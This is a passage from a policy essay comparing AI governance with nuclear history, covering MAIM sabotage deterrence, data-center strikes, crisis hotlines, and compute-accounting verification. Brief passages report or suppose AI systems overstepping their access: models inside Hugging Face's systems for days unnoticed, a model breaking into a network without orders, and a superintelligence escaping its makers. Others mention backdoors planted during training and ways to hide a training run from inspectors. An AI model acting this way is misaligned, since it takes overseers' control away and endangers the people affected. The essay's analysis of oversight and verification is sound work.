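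This likeness is a reason for a government to look for evidence that a rival has a crash program before starting its own to beat it. It should look for industrial effort as well as scientific talent, which for AI means looking for large purchases of chips and electricity. But a government can't learn from history whether it is more likely to overestimate or underestimate a rival. Officials who had learned only from the German case would have been even more complacent about the Soviet one.

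### Builders who warn against their own work

In 1944 Bohr tried to persuade Roosevelt and Churchill to tell the Soviet Union about the bomb before using it, hoping to avoid an arms race. They refused, and agreed to have his activities investigated in case he leaked secrets. The Modern War Institute's *An Algorithmic Loosening of the Atomic Screw* likens the warnings of Albert Einstein and Robert Oppenheimer to those of Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, whose research helped make today's AI possible. In May 2023 Hinton, Bengio and hundreds of others in the field signed a statement ranking the risk of extinction from AI with pandemics and nuclear war.

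Some critics suspect that AI executives exaggerate the danger to make their products sound powerful. That doesn't explain the warnings from Hinton, who left Google in 2023 so that he could speak freely. A stronger objection to the comparison is that nuclear scientists could point to Hiroshima after August 1945, whereas no AI has yet caused a catastrophe of the kind Hinton fears.

Knowing how to build the bomb did not make scientists good at predicting politics. Oppenheimer wrote in 1948 that the Soviet Union would not have a bomb for a long time, and later admitted he had guessed badly. Their knowledge did not make them agree, either. When President Truman had to decide whether to develop the hydrogen bomb, Oppenheimer thought it would be wrong to rely on such a weapon, while Ernest Lawrence and Edward Teller argued that the Soviet Union would surely build one. Truman sided with Lawrence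 and Teller in January 1950.

Warnings from researchers are a good reason to take a danger seriously and to make sure those researchers can reach the people in charge. The warnings don't show which policy to choose, since the scientists on both sides of the hydrogen bomb dispute had all worked on the atomic bomb.

### What the effort costs

The Manhattan Project cost $1.89 billion through the end of 1945. Wellerstein calculates that about 80 percent of this went to the plants that produced fissile material and only 4 percent to Los Alamos, so it was mainly an industrial project. *How big could an “AI Manhattan Project” get?* (Berg and Ho, 2025) puts spending in the peak year at about 0.4 percent of American economic output. The same share of the economy in 2025 would be about $122 billion. The Apollo program reached 0.8 percent, equivalent to $244 billion in 2025.

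AI investment is already much larger than the Manhattan Project was as a share of the economy. The five biggest American technology companies spent $380 billion on buildings and equipment in 2025, and forecasts for 2026 are about double that, or $760 billion. That would be 2.5 percent of the economy as Berg and Ho measured it, about six times the Manhattan Project's peak share. Apricitas, an economics newsletter, puts American investment in data centers, computers and software at more than $1 trillion a year, about 3.5 percent of output. Both figures include spending that has little to do with AI, such as warehouses or ordinary office software. But even if only half of the five companies' 2026 spending were for AI, it would be about three times the Manhattan Project's peak share.

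Five companies may voluntarily spend about six times as much this year as it would cost to match the Manhattan Project's peak, so a government crash program would add little funding. Pooling the companies' chips could matter more. Berg and Ho calculated in July 2025 that putting the country's AI chips under one organization would give the largest project four to five times as much compute, and bring forward its compute growth by about a year.

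Private investment can also stop. AI companies, unlike the Manhattan Project, have to make a profit. Ferguson puts investment over five years at $4 trillion to $9 trillion, and points out that a 10 percent return on the higher figure would require $900 billion of profit a year. If investors stopped expecting such returns, the race could slow without a treaty.

### Large harms and weak defenses

A nuclear war could kill hundreds of millions of people, and those who worry most about AI fear harm on that scale or worse. Hatz found that this is often the main reason people make the comparison. But knowing the scale of a danger is little help in deciding how to respond to it. Deterrence, for example, would not work against a natural pandemic, which could also kill hundreds of millions.

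A more useful likeness is that defenses against both are weak. If a defender stops each of n attempts with probability q, independently of the others, the probability that at least one succeeds is 1 − q^n. When n is 100 and q is 99 percent, that probability is 63 percent. The calculation is the same for 100 warheads flying toward a missile shield and 100 flaws in a company's software. Software flaws can also stay hidden for a long time. Ferguson mentions that Claude Mythos Preview found a 27-year-old flaw in OpenBSD, an operating system that many organizations rely on for security.

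If the defender raises q to 99.9 percent, the attacker's chance falls to about 10 percent. Software makers are more likely to reach that level than missile defenders. When they fix a flaw, they block every later attack that relies on that flaw, and they can send the fix to millions of users almost for free. An interceptor stops one warhead at most, and the enemy can build more warheads. Nuclear strategists therefore turned to deterrence, but the same weakness in defenses against AI-assisted hacking is a reason to invest in them. Engineered diseases fall in between, because many people may die before a vaccine reaches them.

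### Few leaders and the case for détente

Only a few actors lead in AI, as in the early nuclear age. Ferguson counts around five companies, perhaps only two, and two countries. He wants the United States and China to reach a détente, like the easing of tensions between the superpowers in the 1970s, but much sooner:

1. In June 2026 the United States had models that China would probably lack for at least another six months, a situation like the nuclear monopoly of 1945 to 1949.
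2. China has reason to fear a devastating cyberattack in the meantime. It might act first by taking control of the Taiwan Strait and of the chipmaker TSMC.
3. The Soviet Union put off arms talks until it had caught up, but China needs them now because it is behind and vulnerable.
4. The United States should therefore restrain itself, and the two countries should agree to stop models as capable as Mythos from spreading.

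The third step is the weakest. The Soviet Union was also behind and vulnerable in 1946, yet it rejected the Baruch Plan and built its own bomb. There is also less time now. The nuclear monopoly lasted four years, compared with Ferguson's six months, so China might match Mythos before diplomats agree on what to limit.

His argument for American restraint is stronger, because restraint does not need China's consent. AI Frontiers' *Why Racing to Artificial Superintelligence Would Undermine America's National Security* (2025) adds that the monopoly gave the United States unparalleled influence, but the arms race that followed brought it closer to destruction than ever. During the Cuban missile crisis, Kennedy put the chance of war between one in three and even. Restraint in the 1940s might not have prevented that race, however, since Stalin's bomb program was under way before Hiroshima.

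### Sudden war or slow disruption

Some critics would keep the nuclear comparison but choose a different danger. *Today's AI Threat*, a Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists article presented by Stanford's Center for International Security and Cooperation, argues that AI resembles nuclear winter more than nuclear war. In a nuclear winter, smoke from burning cities would block sunlight and ruin harvests around the world, so people could starve in countries that no bomb had hit. According to the article, AI is likely to do harm through similarly complex chains of events, with disinformation and political polarization as early examples. It warns that comparing AI to a sudden nuclear attack encourages the all-or-nothing thinking that made the arms race so dangerous.

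This is a useful correction for harms that build up gradually, because a threat of retaliation can't deter a harm that nobody decided to cause. But nuclear winter would still begin with a war, so governments can prevent it by preventing the war. Slow damage from AI might have no such starting point. The article also came out about two years before Mythos Preview, which made sudden harm through hacking much easier to imagine.

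Kapoor and Narayanan wrote *The missing quadrant in responses to AI* (November 2026) with Rishi Bommasani. In it, they again expect people and organizations to set the pace of AI's effects, even though they think its capabilities will keep improving quickly. They therefore urge institutional reform and call society's resilience the most neglected defense against AI risks.

The early history of the bomb partly supports the critics, because American bomber crews still could not reliably hit a target three years after Hiroshima. But the bomb affected the people of Hiroshima without their having to change anything. Likewise, a criminal with a capable model can shut down a hospital that has never used AI. Resilience is still a good answer to that danger, as long as the hospital has its backups and software fixes in place before the attack.

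## Whether nuclear deterrence carries over

Backups and software fixes can limit the damage from an AI attack, but they would do little to help a country whose rival was about to build superintelligence. The best-known proposal for that situation is mutual assured AI malfunction (MAIM), in which states threaten to sabotage such a project. MAIM is named after mutual assured destruction (MAD), but it works differently and depends on different assumptions.

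### What mutual assured destruction needs

MAD rests on five conditions:

1. Enough of each side's nuclear forces would survive a surprise attack to strike back.
2. Each side knows roughly what the other's weapons can do.
3. The forbidden act, a nuclear attack, is unmistakable.
4. The victim would know who attacked.
5. Retaliation would do more harm than any attacker could bear.

Wildeford and Delaney give a similar list and add that warheads do not launch themselves, so a state can keep them for decades with little risk of losing control of them.

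Survival takes the most effort. In an interview with 80,000 Hours, Sam Winter-Levy of the Carnegie Endowment and Nikita Lalwani, a former White House official, describe how states achieve it. The United States spreads its warheads among missiles in silos, submarines and bombers. Russia and China also drive missiles around on trucks, and Britain relies on submarines alone. An attacker with a 90 percent chance of sinking each of ten submarines would have only a 35 percent chance of sinking them all, and one survivor could destroy dozens of cities.

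A formula in *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025) shows why this matters. Suppose a first strike costs I to prepare and has a probability π of disarming the enemy, which would win the attacker a prize worth V. If the strike fails, retaliation does the attacker damage D. Striking pays only if

V > (I + (1 − π)D) / π

Let D be 100 and I be 1. If π is 10 percent, the prize has to be worth 910, about nine times the damage of a nuclear war. If π is 90 percent, a prize worth about 12 is enough. Deterrence therefore depends on keeping π low as well as D high.

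Real nuclear rivals have met these conditions only roughly. For decades China had about 20 missiles that could reach the continental United States, and it could not be sure that any would survive an attack. American leaders still had to consider that one might. So it isn't enough for critics to show that MAIM falls short of the ideal, since MAD does too.

### The argument for MAIM

Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang (2025) set out the idea in *Superintelligence Strategy*. Their argument has five main premises:

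1. A state that alone had superintelligence could threaten its rivals' survival, or could lose control of a system that did.
2. Rivals would see the attempt in time to act.
3. They could sabotage it, by means ranging from covert cyberattacks to airstrikes on data centers.
4. Their threat to do so is credible, because they would rather risk a war than be at another state's mercy.
5. Both sides know all this, so neither makes the attempt.

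The paper presents MAIM partly as the situation the leading AI powers are already in, and partly as something governments should make more stable.

Under MAD, a state can own thousands of warheads and is punished only if it uses them, whereas under MAIM it is punished for trying to build superintelligence at all. *AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option* (Hendrycks and Khoja, 2025), a reply to critics, accepts this difference and compares MAIM to American efforts to stop Iran's nuclear program. The closest precedents are therefore attacks on countries that were trying to get the bomb, rather than the Cold War standoff.

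### What attacks on nuclear programs achieved

In June 1981 Israeli aircraft destroyed Iraq's Osirak reactor, near Baghdad, before it started operating. Iraq never rebuilt it, but Saddam Hussein then began a much larger secret program to enrich uranium. Inspectors learned the program's full extent only after Iraq lost the 1991 Gulf War. Scholars still disagree about whether the strike delayed an Iraqi bomb or sped up work on it, partly because French technicians and IAEA inspectors would have been watching the reactor.

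The computer worm Stuxnet, which most experts attribute to the United States and Israel, attacked Iran's enrichment plant at Natanz in about 2009 and 2010. It changed the speed of the centrifuges until they broke, while the operators' screens showed normal readings. By common estimates, it destroyed about 1,000 of some 9,000 centrifuges. Iran replaced them within months, and estimates of the delay to its nuclear program range from almost nothing to about two years.

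The Israeli and American strikes of June 2025 did far more damage. They destroyed or badly damaged all of Iran's known enrichment plants except perhaps one at Isfahan, according to Reuters' *IAEA increasingly concerned about Iranian enrichment plant, its report says* (2026). Iran declared that plant to the IAEA on June 12, the day before the attack began, and inspectors have never seen it. Since the attack, inspectors have been only to the Bushehr power plant, and Iran refuses to discuss their return to other sites while the United States threatens more attacks, according to Associated Press' *Iran tells UN nuclear agency that monitoring can't proceed* (2026).

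A new war began on February 28, 2026, and Iran's nuclear facilities came under attack again (Hürriyet Daily News, *UN nuclear watchdog urges Iran to take ‘steps’ towards inspections*). Five months later, experts warned that Iran might still have enough enriched uranium for up to ten bombs after further processing (ynet, *Five months into US-Israeli strike campaign, Iran's nuclear program remains a threat*, 2026). American intelligence analysts doubted that the strikes would soften Iran's negotiating position (Asharq Al-Awsat, *US Intelligence Says Military Action Unlikely to Change Iran’s Negotiating Position*, 2026).

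The attacks on Iran delayed its nuclear program, and the one on Iraq may have done the same. Neither country had a bomb by late 2026, so delay can matter a lot, especially if something else happens in the meantime, as the Gulf War did in Iraq. But none of the attacks persuaded the target to give up, and the 2025 strikes led to the attackers losing most of the information they could get from inspectors. Sabotaging an AI project could also leave the attacker with less information if the developer moved the work somewhere secret.

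Iraq and Iran also had no nuclear weapons to retaliate with. The United States was more careful with China, a bigger opponent, even before China had nuclear weapons. President Kennedy's administration considered attacking China's nuclear sites and sounded out Moscow about helping, but the United States never attacked, and China tested its first bomb in October 1964. A state that carried out MAIM's threat against the United States or China today would be striking a country with hundreds or thousands of nuclear warheads.

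### Is a rival's superintelligence worth a war?

Wildeford and Delaney doubt that one country would get far enough ahead in AI to dominate the others. China was only about six months behind when they wrote in April 2025. It might steal AI technology it could not develop itself, and it could protect enough of its nuclear forces to retaliate after a first strike.

Hendrycks and Khoja answer that a short lead could become overwhelming if a country fully automated its AI research. A comment replying to Wildeford and Delaney adds that the danger to a state comes from the gap between its AI and its rival's, however advanced either is. By that reasoning, stealing a rival's model weights is a kind of MAIM attack, because it narrows the gap. Theft may even be the better choice for a country that is behind, since it gains a model without destroying anything the victim would feel bound to avenge. *Superpowers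 and AGI* (2026), from the Washington think tank CNAS, recommends that the United States prepare to steal China's model weights if China gets AGI first.

The leading state could try to reassure its rivals, but Delaney sees little that it could credibly promise, because nobody could enforce its promises once it had a decisive advantage. It might write into its AI's basic instructions that the AI must never help overthrow a foreign government or build a successor AI without this rule, but Delaney suspects the United States would be reluctant to accept such a strict limit.

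A promise would do even less to reduce the danger of losing control. If a superintelligence escaped its makers, it would threaten both China and American allies, whatever Washington intended. This part of the premise applies even if no country wants to dominate another, but it depends on governments taking the danger seriously, and China's may not.

### Seeing the project and stopping it

AI Frontiers' *Superintelligence Deterrence Has an Observability Problem* (2025) argues that governments would find it harder to follow a rival's progress than MAIM assumes. David Abecassis of MIRI objects that self-improving AI might reach superintelligence within days or weeks, too fast for anyone to respond. Hendrycks and Khoja reply that in most projections this takes months to years. If it happened faster, they think transparency measures would let states act on earlier warning signs.

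Events since then suggest that outsiders could have enough time but still lack the information. Anthropic's models had been improving unusually fast for about a year before METR measured the change, and METR did so from inside the company. A foreign intelligence service would have to get similar evidence without the company's permission. The transparency that Hendrycks and Khoja rely on for the fast case would have to be in place beforehand, and very little of it exists now.

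Sabotage looks easier than detection, at least for now. Hendrycks and Khoja point out that frontier data centers are so large and give off so much heat that developers can't easily bury them. Most AI companies have weak security, and a powerful state could block the supply of the best chips for months or years. Delaney mentions a subtler method, where China plants a hidden flaw in an American model during training, or just claims to have done so. American commanders might then be afraid to use the model for anything important.

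The 2026 war with Iran tested the physical part of this argument. By March 9, Iran had struck two Amazon data centers in the United Arab Emirates (Kahn, 2026, *Iran's attacks on Amazon data centers in UAE, Bahrain*). By August, Iran and the United States had attacked at least five data centers in the region (Goldman, 2026, *AI data centers have become sitting ducks in the Iran war*). An insurance executive told Goldman that the buildings were essentially giant warehouses and that owners could do little to harden them against bombs and drones. A data center in Bahrain was hit on April 30, and Amazon's status page still showed a disruption in the region at the time of Goldman's article.

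But customers could usually get their data and computing power from another site. Cloud companies build in this redundancy to cope with storms and cut cables, and it works against missiles too. The attacks therefore support both sides of the argument, because a state can easily damage a data center but may not stop the work by doing so. A frontier training run would be harder to move than an ordinary customer's data, because few other sites have enough chips.

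### Whether the threat would deter

Iskander Rehman and two colleagues object that a developer loses little by ignoring the threat, because it loses the project whether it stops voluntarily or is successfully sabotaged. In the earlier formula, suppose π is the chance that the project survives sabotage and I is its cost. If sabotage does no harm beyond the loss of the project, D is zero, and continuing is worthwhile whenever V is greater than I/π. With a 70 percent chance of survival, superintelligence would have to be worth only about 1.4 times what it cost. MAD deters because D is enormous, but MAIM threatens no comparable harm.

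Hendrycks and Khoja reply that MAIM can help even if a state continues development. Its rivals could begin with small attacks to show what worries them, and the developer would have to divert money from research to protection. The rivals could also reserve their threats for especially dangerous methods, such as AI research without human involvement. I have found no better answer to Rehman's objection.

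A developer that complied would give up only one method and keep most of its project, whereas one that defied the threat could lose everything. D would then be the value of the rest of the project, which is far from zero.

The saboteur would also have to be willing to act. Wildeford and Delaney note that American nuclear policy in 2018 left open a nuclear response to a sufficiently damaging cyberattack, so China's leaders might prefer the uncertain prospect of American domination to an immediate risk of nuclear war. Delaney adds that AI infrastructure is so integrated into the economy and the armed forces that the victim might see an attack as more aggressive than the attacker intended. Each side could also believe it was defending itself. Rehman and colleagues call the threat of sabotage coercive, while Hendrycks and Khoja think the real aggressor is the state that seeks total dominance.

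In 2025 Wildeford and Delaney described missile strikes on data centers as unacceptable. The Gulf attacks have weakened the norm against such strikes, much as Hendrycks and Khoja predicted that norms would adapt. But Iran struck regional sites during a war already under way, and justified at least one attack by saying that Amazon worked for American military intelligence. Bombing a data center inside a nuclear-armed country in peacetime would be a much bigger step.

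Hendrycks and Khoja also argue that MAIM does not need attribution, because a developer may fear sabotage without knowing who would carry it out. That is true of the fear of losing a project, but they also want early attacks to warn the developer that it has crossed a line. A developer that can't identify the attacker won't know whose line it crossed or whom to negotiate with.

Finally, both sides have to understand the threat. In its report, CNAS urges American officials to rehearse how and at what point they might intervene against a Chinese AGI project. An AI-generated summary in OECD's *US Think Tank Proposes Military Strikes on Chinese AI Data Centers* (2026) describes the report as suggesting military strikes, which goes further than the report's own summary. Chinese officials who read such accounts would learn that Americans were thinking about an attack, but not what would provoke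 one. Even Hendrycks and Khoja consider "AGI" too empty a threshold to shape a rival's expectations.

### How often sabotage would work

If a rival has a 50 percent chance of detecting a bid for superintelligence in time, and a 60 percent chance of stopping it by sabotage once detected, it will stop the bid 30 percent of the time (0.5 × 0.6). The table shows how this figure changes with the developer's precautions and the length of the project.

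| Situation | Detected in time | Sabotage succeeds | Bid stopped |
|---|---|---|---|
| One site, no backup | 50% | 60% | 30% |
| Backup copy of the weights | 50% | 30% | 15% |
| Second, hidden site | 25% | 36% | 9% |
| Long, visible build-up | 87.5% | 60% | 52.5% |
| Long build-up and two attempts at sabotage | 87.5% | 84% | 73.5% |

The backup row assumes that the developer can resume on other chips in half the cases where sabotage would otherwise have stopped it. If a second site could finish the work alone, the saboteur has to find and disable both, and that row assumes the same independent odds for each. If finding one site always revealed the other, the saboteur would stop the bid 18 percent of the time instead of 9. The long build-up gives the saboteur three independent chances to detect the bid, each at 50 percent.

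Delaney's estimates for the whole argument fall in a similar range. He gives a 70 percent chance that China will expect American superintelligence to leave it nearly powerless, a 60 percent chance that it will then delay American AI by at least six months through sabotage, and a 60 percent chance that the United States will then back down. Although each step is fairly likely, the chance of all three is only about 25 percent, based on one analyst's guesses.

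A 30 percent chance of nuclear retaliation would deter almost any government, but the same chance of losing a data center might not. Today's frontier AI projects most resemble a long build-up, because the largest sites take about two years to construct. As better algorithms reduce the number of chips needed for the same work, developers will find it easier to hide a second site.

Redundancy makes deterrence more stable under MAD, where extra submarines protect the ability to retaliate, but weakens it under MAIM, where extra data centers protect the project that the threat is supposed to stop. Supporters of MAIM therefore want states to leave their AI projects open to attack. According to Delaney, this would include building data centers far from cities and military bases and deliberately stopping short of the highest level of security.

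Agreeing to stay vulnerable has a precedent in the 1972 treaty between the United States and the Soviet Union, which strictly limited their missile defenses so that neither could hope to block the other's retaliation. But a missile defense protected only against the other superpower's missiles, whereas good computer security also keeps out criminals. A company that left its model weights exposed to Chinese intelligence would make them easier for others to steal, and a stolen model could spread to people whom nobody can deter.

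### Whether AI could defeat nuclear forces

MAIM assumes that superintelligence might overcome a rival's nuclear weapons. Winter-Levy and Lalwani consider three ways it could do so: destroying every weapon at once, disabling the networks that carry launch orders, and building missile defenses good enough to stop retaliation. They are skeptical, especially about destroying submarines, because radar hardly penetrates seawater, the attacker would have to find every vessel at the same time, and the defender could use decoys and jamming. They allow that a very fast AI takeoff could change this. Goldstein and Salib (2025), in *Nuclear Deterrence in the Age of AGI*, are also unsure that AGI could disarm a nuclear power, since the weapons are simple and not connected to networks. If deterrence holds, they expect the winner of an AGI race to gain an advantage in proxy wars but not to be able to rule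 the world. If deterrence seems about to fail, states might adopt "dead hand" systems that launch automatically, which would make an accidental war more likely. Defenders may also be slow to adapt. *Preserving security in a world with powerful AI* (2025) notes that the first of the new US Columbia-class submarines, begun in 2020, is due to be finished in 2031. On this evidence, nuclear deterrence looks likely to survive gradual progress in AI, which weakens the case for risking a war to stop that progress, but it is uncertain whether deterrence would survive a sudden leap.

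### Tools for a crisis

Some Cold War tools depended only on both governments wanting to avoid an accidental conflict, not on the special properties of nuclear weapons. Washington and Moscow set up a hotline in 1963, after messages during the Cuban missile crisis had taken hours to get through. In 1972 they agreed on rules to keep their warships from colliding or staging mock attacks on each other.

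AI has already given the United States and China a reason to want hotlines. *AI Almost Started a U.S.–China War* (Biddle, 2026), which relies on reporting by CNN, describes how an American military analyst used a language model to write an intelligence report in the spring of 2026. The report indicated that a Chinese ship in the Middle East was carrying parts for a nuclear weapons program. This was false, but the military quickly prepared to intercept the ship by force. A call to Beijing might have slowed things down, but it could hardly have settled the matter. China would have denied the charge whether or not it was true, so the Americans would still have had to check the report themselves.

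In September 2026 the United States and China agreed to hold a regular dialogue on AI and create a channel for communicating about AI incidents. Lonergan (2026), in *Can Washington and China Build Confidence Around AI and Stability?*, calls these confidence-building measures, meaning voluntary steps that make rivals more transparent to each other. They include no enforcement or verification and would not slow either country's AI development. They are therefore modest, but easier to accept than mutual assured AI malfunction (MAIM), under which each side must tolerate the other's ability to sabotage its AI projects.

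An incident channel would be most useful when an AI system attacks someone without orders. If an American model broke into a Chinese network, Washington could say so, explain what the model had been doing and help shut it down before Beijing drew its own conclusions. But Washington would first have to know about the break-in. OpenAI's models had been inside Hugging Face's systems for days before the company realized it. The channel would work better if developers had to tell their own government about such incidents immediately.

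Crisis communication also requires the other side to answer. When the United States shot down a Chinese balloon in February 2023, China's defense minister declined a call from his American counterpart. Officials can reduce the risk of an unanswered call by deciding in advance who will respond, how quickly, and what information they will share.

Agreed red lines are harder to arrange. Hendrycks and Khoja argue that they need not be precise, and cite American hints that a sufficiently destructive cyberattack could bring a nuclear response. No rival has tested where that line lies. But a vague line is much easier to cross gradually when the activity is routine. AI companies automate a little more of their research every month for ordinary commercial reasons, whereas taking down a power grid is an unusual and obviously hostile act.

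Governments could make a line on automated research more definite by tying it to a number, such as the share of code changes that still need human help, which Google has already measured. Two governments could agree to consult each other if that share fell below a certain level at any leading company. They would have to trust the companies' figures at first, but a false alarm would do far less harm if it led to a consultation than if it led to an attack. In its account of the September meeting, China affirmed that AI must stay under human control. Officials could start by specifying which decisions in AI research a person must approve.

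## Whether nonproliferation, inspections and treaties carry over

If the United States and China agreed that a person must approve certain decisions in AI research, each would want to check that the other was complying. Nuclear diplomacy has more than fifty years of experience with such checks. Panda (2026) distinguishes two purposes they served in *Trust, but P(verify)*, an essay with James McKeon. The IAEA inspects a state's civilian nuclear program to check whether it really is civilian, while arms control treaties let rival states check each other's compliance with agreed limits on weapons or tests. People who apply nuclear history to AI often draw on both without distinguishing them.

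The International Atomic Energy Agency mostly inspects countries without nuclear weapons, and it can report violations to the United Nations Security Council. The United States and China each have a veto there, so an agreement to limit their AI would last only as long as both thought they were better off with it.

### The nonproliferation bargain

In 1963 US Defense Secretary Robert McNamara expected that eight more countries might have nuclear weapons within ten years, according to Asterisk's *The Puzzle of Non-Proliferation*. Only China and Israel had them by then. India and South Africa built bombs later, and Sweden, Australia, Japan and West Germany never did. Fear that nuclear weapons would spread so widely led the superpowers to cooperate on the NPT in the middle of the Cold War.

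The treaty's bargain depended on suppliers who could withhold peaceful nuclear technology. Horowitz and Kahn describe the result as an export cartel, which works only if its members control something others can't get elsewhere. The bargain also depended on countries that could do without the bomb. Most could if their neighbors did too, and many had a nuclear-armed ally.

An AI version of Atoms for Peace might offer countries network access to the best models if they promised not to train models above an agreed size. This access would be easier for suppliers to withdraw than nuclear technology was. India kept its Canadian reactor after using it to make plutonium for a bomb, but an AI company can cut off a customer within hours.

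Customers of a foreign AI supplier would see the risk of being cut off as the main flaw in the arrangement. The IAEA has dealt with a similar fear about nuclear fuel by keeping a reserve of low-enriched uranium in Kazakhstan for countries whose suppliers cut them off for political reasons. A data center in a neutral country could do the same for AI, but it would need a copy of the model weights, which would give thieves one more place to steal them from.

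Access is also worth less when anyone can download a model that is only about half a year behind. The bargain might still attract countries with no realistic chance of building frontier AI. It offers little to China, which already builds its own models, so limits on China would have to come from a treaty between rivals.

### Counting plutonium and counting computation

IAEA inspectors check a nuclear plant much as auditors check a warehouse:

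material unaccounted for = opening stock + deliveries − shipments − closing stock

The answer is rarely zero, because no measurement is perfect. If a plant separates 8 metric tons of plutonium a year and inspectors can measure it to within 1 percent, 80 kilograms could disappear without the inspectors being sure. That is ten significant quantities, so they also use seals, cameras and surprise visits.

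IAEA inspections aim for timely detection, which means noticing that a significant quantity of nuclear material is missing before the state could turn it into a bomb. Highly enriched uranium and separated plutonium are nearly ready to use in a bomb, so the standard goal is to detect a loss within a month. The goal is three months for plutonium in used fuel and a year for low-enriched uranium.

States have to declare their material first, which helps even when they lie. Baker (2023), in *Nuclear Arms Control Verification and Lessons for AI Treaties*, points out that a detailed lie is easier to disprove than a vague one. Syria said it had bought large amounts of barite, a heavy mineral, to shield radiotherapy rooms in hospitals, but the shipping documents said it was for filtering acid. The IAEA noted the mismatch in the report where it concluded that Syria had very likely tried to build a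 secret reactor.

Baker, Kulp and colleagues (2025), in *Verifying International Agreements on AI*, propose "compute accounting" for large AI projects:

unaccounted computation = what the chips did − what the declared work needed

Inspectors could estimate how much computation a set of chips has done from the number of chips and their power use. As with plutonium, a small percentage error can leave a large amount unexplained. If 100,000 chips each sustain 4 × 10^14 operations a second, they do about 1.3 × 10^27 operations in a year, and an error of 1 percent leaves 1.3 × 10^25 unexplained. *How to Catch a GPU* (Koopmanschap and Barten, 2026) compares treaty proposals that would ban training runs above limits ranging from 10^24 to 10^27 operations. The unexplained amount is small compared with the highest limit, but it is enough for a dozen runs slightly above the lowest.

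Inspectors also have to check that the declared work matches what the chips did. *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* (2026) suggests recording a short digital fingerprint of all the data that enters and leaves a data center, along with the time. Inspectors can later ask the owner to show that the declared work matches the fingerprints, which prevents the owner from changing its account afterward. MIRI's *Summary* (2026) describes a version in which the auditors never see the data.

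Engineers have started to build such systems. Amodo's *AI Verification is needed for the US & China to pace AI development* describes a pilot on one rack of Nvidia chips, and a test site where a government-funded team tries to defeat the monitoring and publishes its findings, including failures. Amodo is building the pilot, so the paper shows that trials are under way but not that the methods will stop a determined government.

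*AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks* (2026) notes that nuclear inspectors rely on physical measurements that experts can check against objective standards, while AI has no comparable way to detect a harmful outcome in advance. Compute accounting gives inspectors something physical to measure, but even perfect accounting would not show how dangerous a model is, so they would still have to test what it can do.

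Timely detection is harder too. A state that diverts plutonium needs time to make a bomb, whereas a finished model is ready to use and copy at once. Daley therefore argues that a system gives no warning if it detects a forbidden training run only after someone has copied the model. Inspectors would have to detect the run while it is under way.

### The case for transfer

Baker's 2023 study makes the strongest argument that nuclear verification can carry over to AI. It reviews treaties against proliferation, treaties limiting American and Soviet or Russian weapons, and bans on nuclear tests. For each kind of treaty, the strongest verification system has had no known major failure. Weaker, earlier systems did fail. The IAEA at first concentrated on sites that states had declared, and repeatedly missed secret ones. After inspectors discovered how close Iraq had come to a bomb, governments gave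 the agency much wider powers to look beyond declared sites.

The argument then takes the main objections to inspecting AI and compares each with something states have already accepted:

1. Inspections might expose secrets. But nearly all states disclosed where their nuclear energy plants were, and the superpowers even disclosed their missile bases. About 30 American monitors lived beside a Soviet missile factory to check what left it.
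2. Inspections cost money and interrupt work. By Baker's rough calculation, inspecting large AI data centers would cost about as much as nuclear inspections or less.
3. Governments have no precedent for inspecting AI. The strongest nuclear systems also grew out of weaker ones. The IAEA began with research reactors, and the superpowers tried on-site inspections on intermediate-range missiles before long-range ones.

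Baker's hopeful conclusion about AI therefore depends on engineers developing affordable ways to check chips without exposing secrets, and on governments setting up a limited inspection system that they can expand quickly.

Later work supports the technical part. The Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative's *Verification for International AI Governance* finds that governments could verify rules on AI in data centers within a few years if they made a serious effort. They would need special monitoring hardware and a data center that both sides trusted to analyze the results. Baker and colleagues describe six largely independent kinds of check, three that use hardware and three that rely on people (whistleblower programs, interviews and intelligence agencies). The hardware needs much more development before a state could trust it, but governments could start whistleblower programs fairly soon.

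The nuclear record is encouraging but limited. Baker counts at most a few known attempts at serious violations under each of the strongest systems, but undiscovered violations would not appear in the record.

People also disagree about what made nuclear agreements possible. Center for Humane Technology's *We Need AI Treaties* mainly credits technology, while Panda and McKeon think the main obstacles were political. Each view fits part of the history. The first limits on long-range missiles depended on satellites that could count silos. But the Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty has a working detection network and is still not in force, because several countries that must ratify it have not done so.

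### A hidden training run

Suppose a treaty requires governments to declare any training run above 10^27 operations, and one of them decides to cheat. Each of its chips sustains 4 × 10^14 operations a second, about 40 percent of the top speed of an Nvidia H100. The run takes

time = operations ÷ (chips × speed per chip)

With 100,000 chips, this is 2.5 × 10^7 seconds, or about 290 days. With 10,000 chips, it is about eight years.

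The larger site would need more than 100 megawatts. Koopmanschap and Barten think a state would struggle to hide it, though they don't rule it out. A site with 10,000 chips draws about 10 megawatts, roughly the level at which satellite searches start to miss data centers, but its cooling equipment would look too large for the building. With 1,000 chips, the cooling equipment looks like a hospital's or a supermarket's, and 100 chips fit in a shipping container.

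In the first year the treaty looks enforceable, because a site small enough to hide would take far too long to train the model. But as algorithms improve, the same site could train it faster. The table shows how long 10,000 chips would take to train an equally capable model if the run started later, for three possible rates of efficiency improvement.

| Start of the run | Efficiency doubles yearly | Triples yearly | Grows tenfold yearly |
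|---|---|---|---|
| Now | 7.9 years | 7.9 years | 7.9 years |
| In one year | 4.0 years | 2.6 years | 290 days |
| In two years | 2.0 years | 11 months | 29 days |
| In three years | 1 year | 107 days | 3 days |

If efficiency triples every year, a cheater with 10,000 chips would finish soonest by waiting two years before starting. The model would be ready in just under three years, instead of the eight it would take if the cheater started immediately. Monthly inspections would have several chances to catch a 107-day training run, but they could easily miss a three-day run.

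By the third year, training the model would take only about 3.7 × 10^25 operations, far below the treaty's limit, so the government would no longer have to cheat. The parties would have to keep lowering the limit to cover the same capability, which would bring many more sites under inspection, including much smaller ones.

A cheater could also scatter the chips across many sites. Ten sites with 10,000 chips each could finish the original run in 290 days, or about 19 months if slow connections between them halved their speed. Scattering helps only if small sites are much harder to find. If inspectors have a 20 percent chance of finding each of ten sites, independently of the others, they have an 89 percent chance of finding at least one. With 100 sites of 1,000 chips and a 0.5 percent chance for each, that falls to 39 percent. But more sites also mean more staff who might reveal the project.

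A cheater needs chips that nobody is tracking. Epoch AI traced 15.7 million of the world's approximately 20.2 million frontier AI chips to the companies that own them. Koopmanschap and Barten expect that investigators could trace much of the rest, leaving perhaps a million untraced, enough for ten sites of 100,000 chips each.

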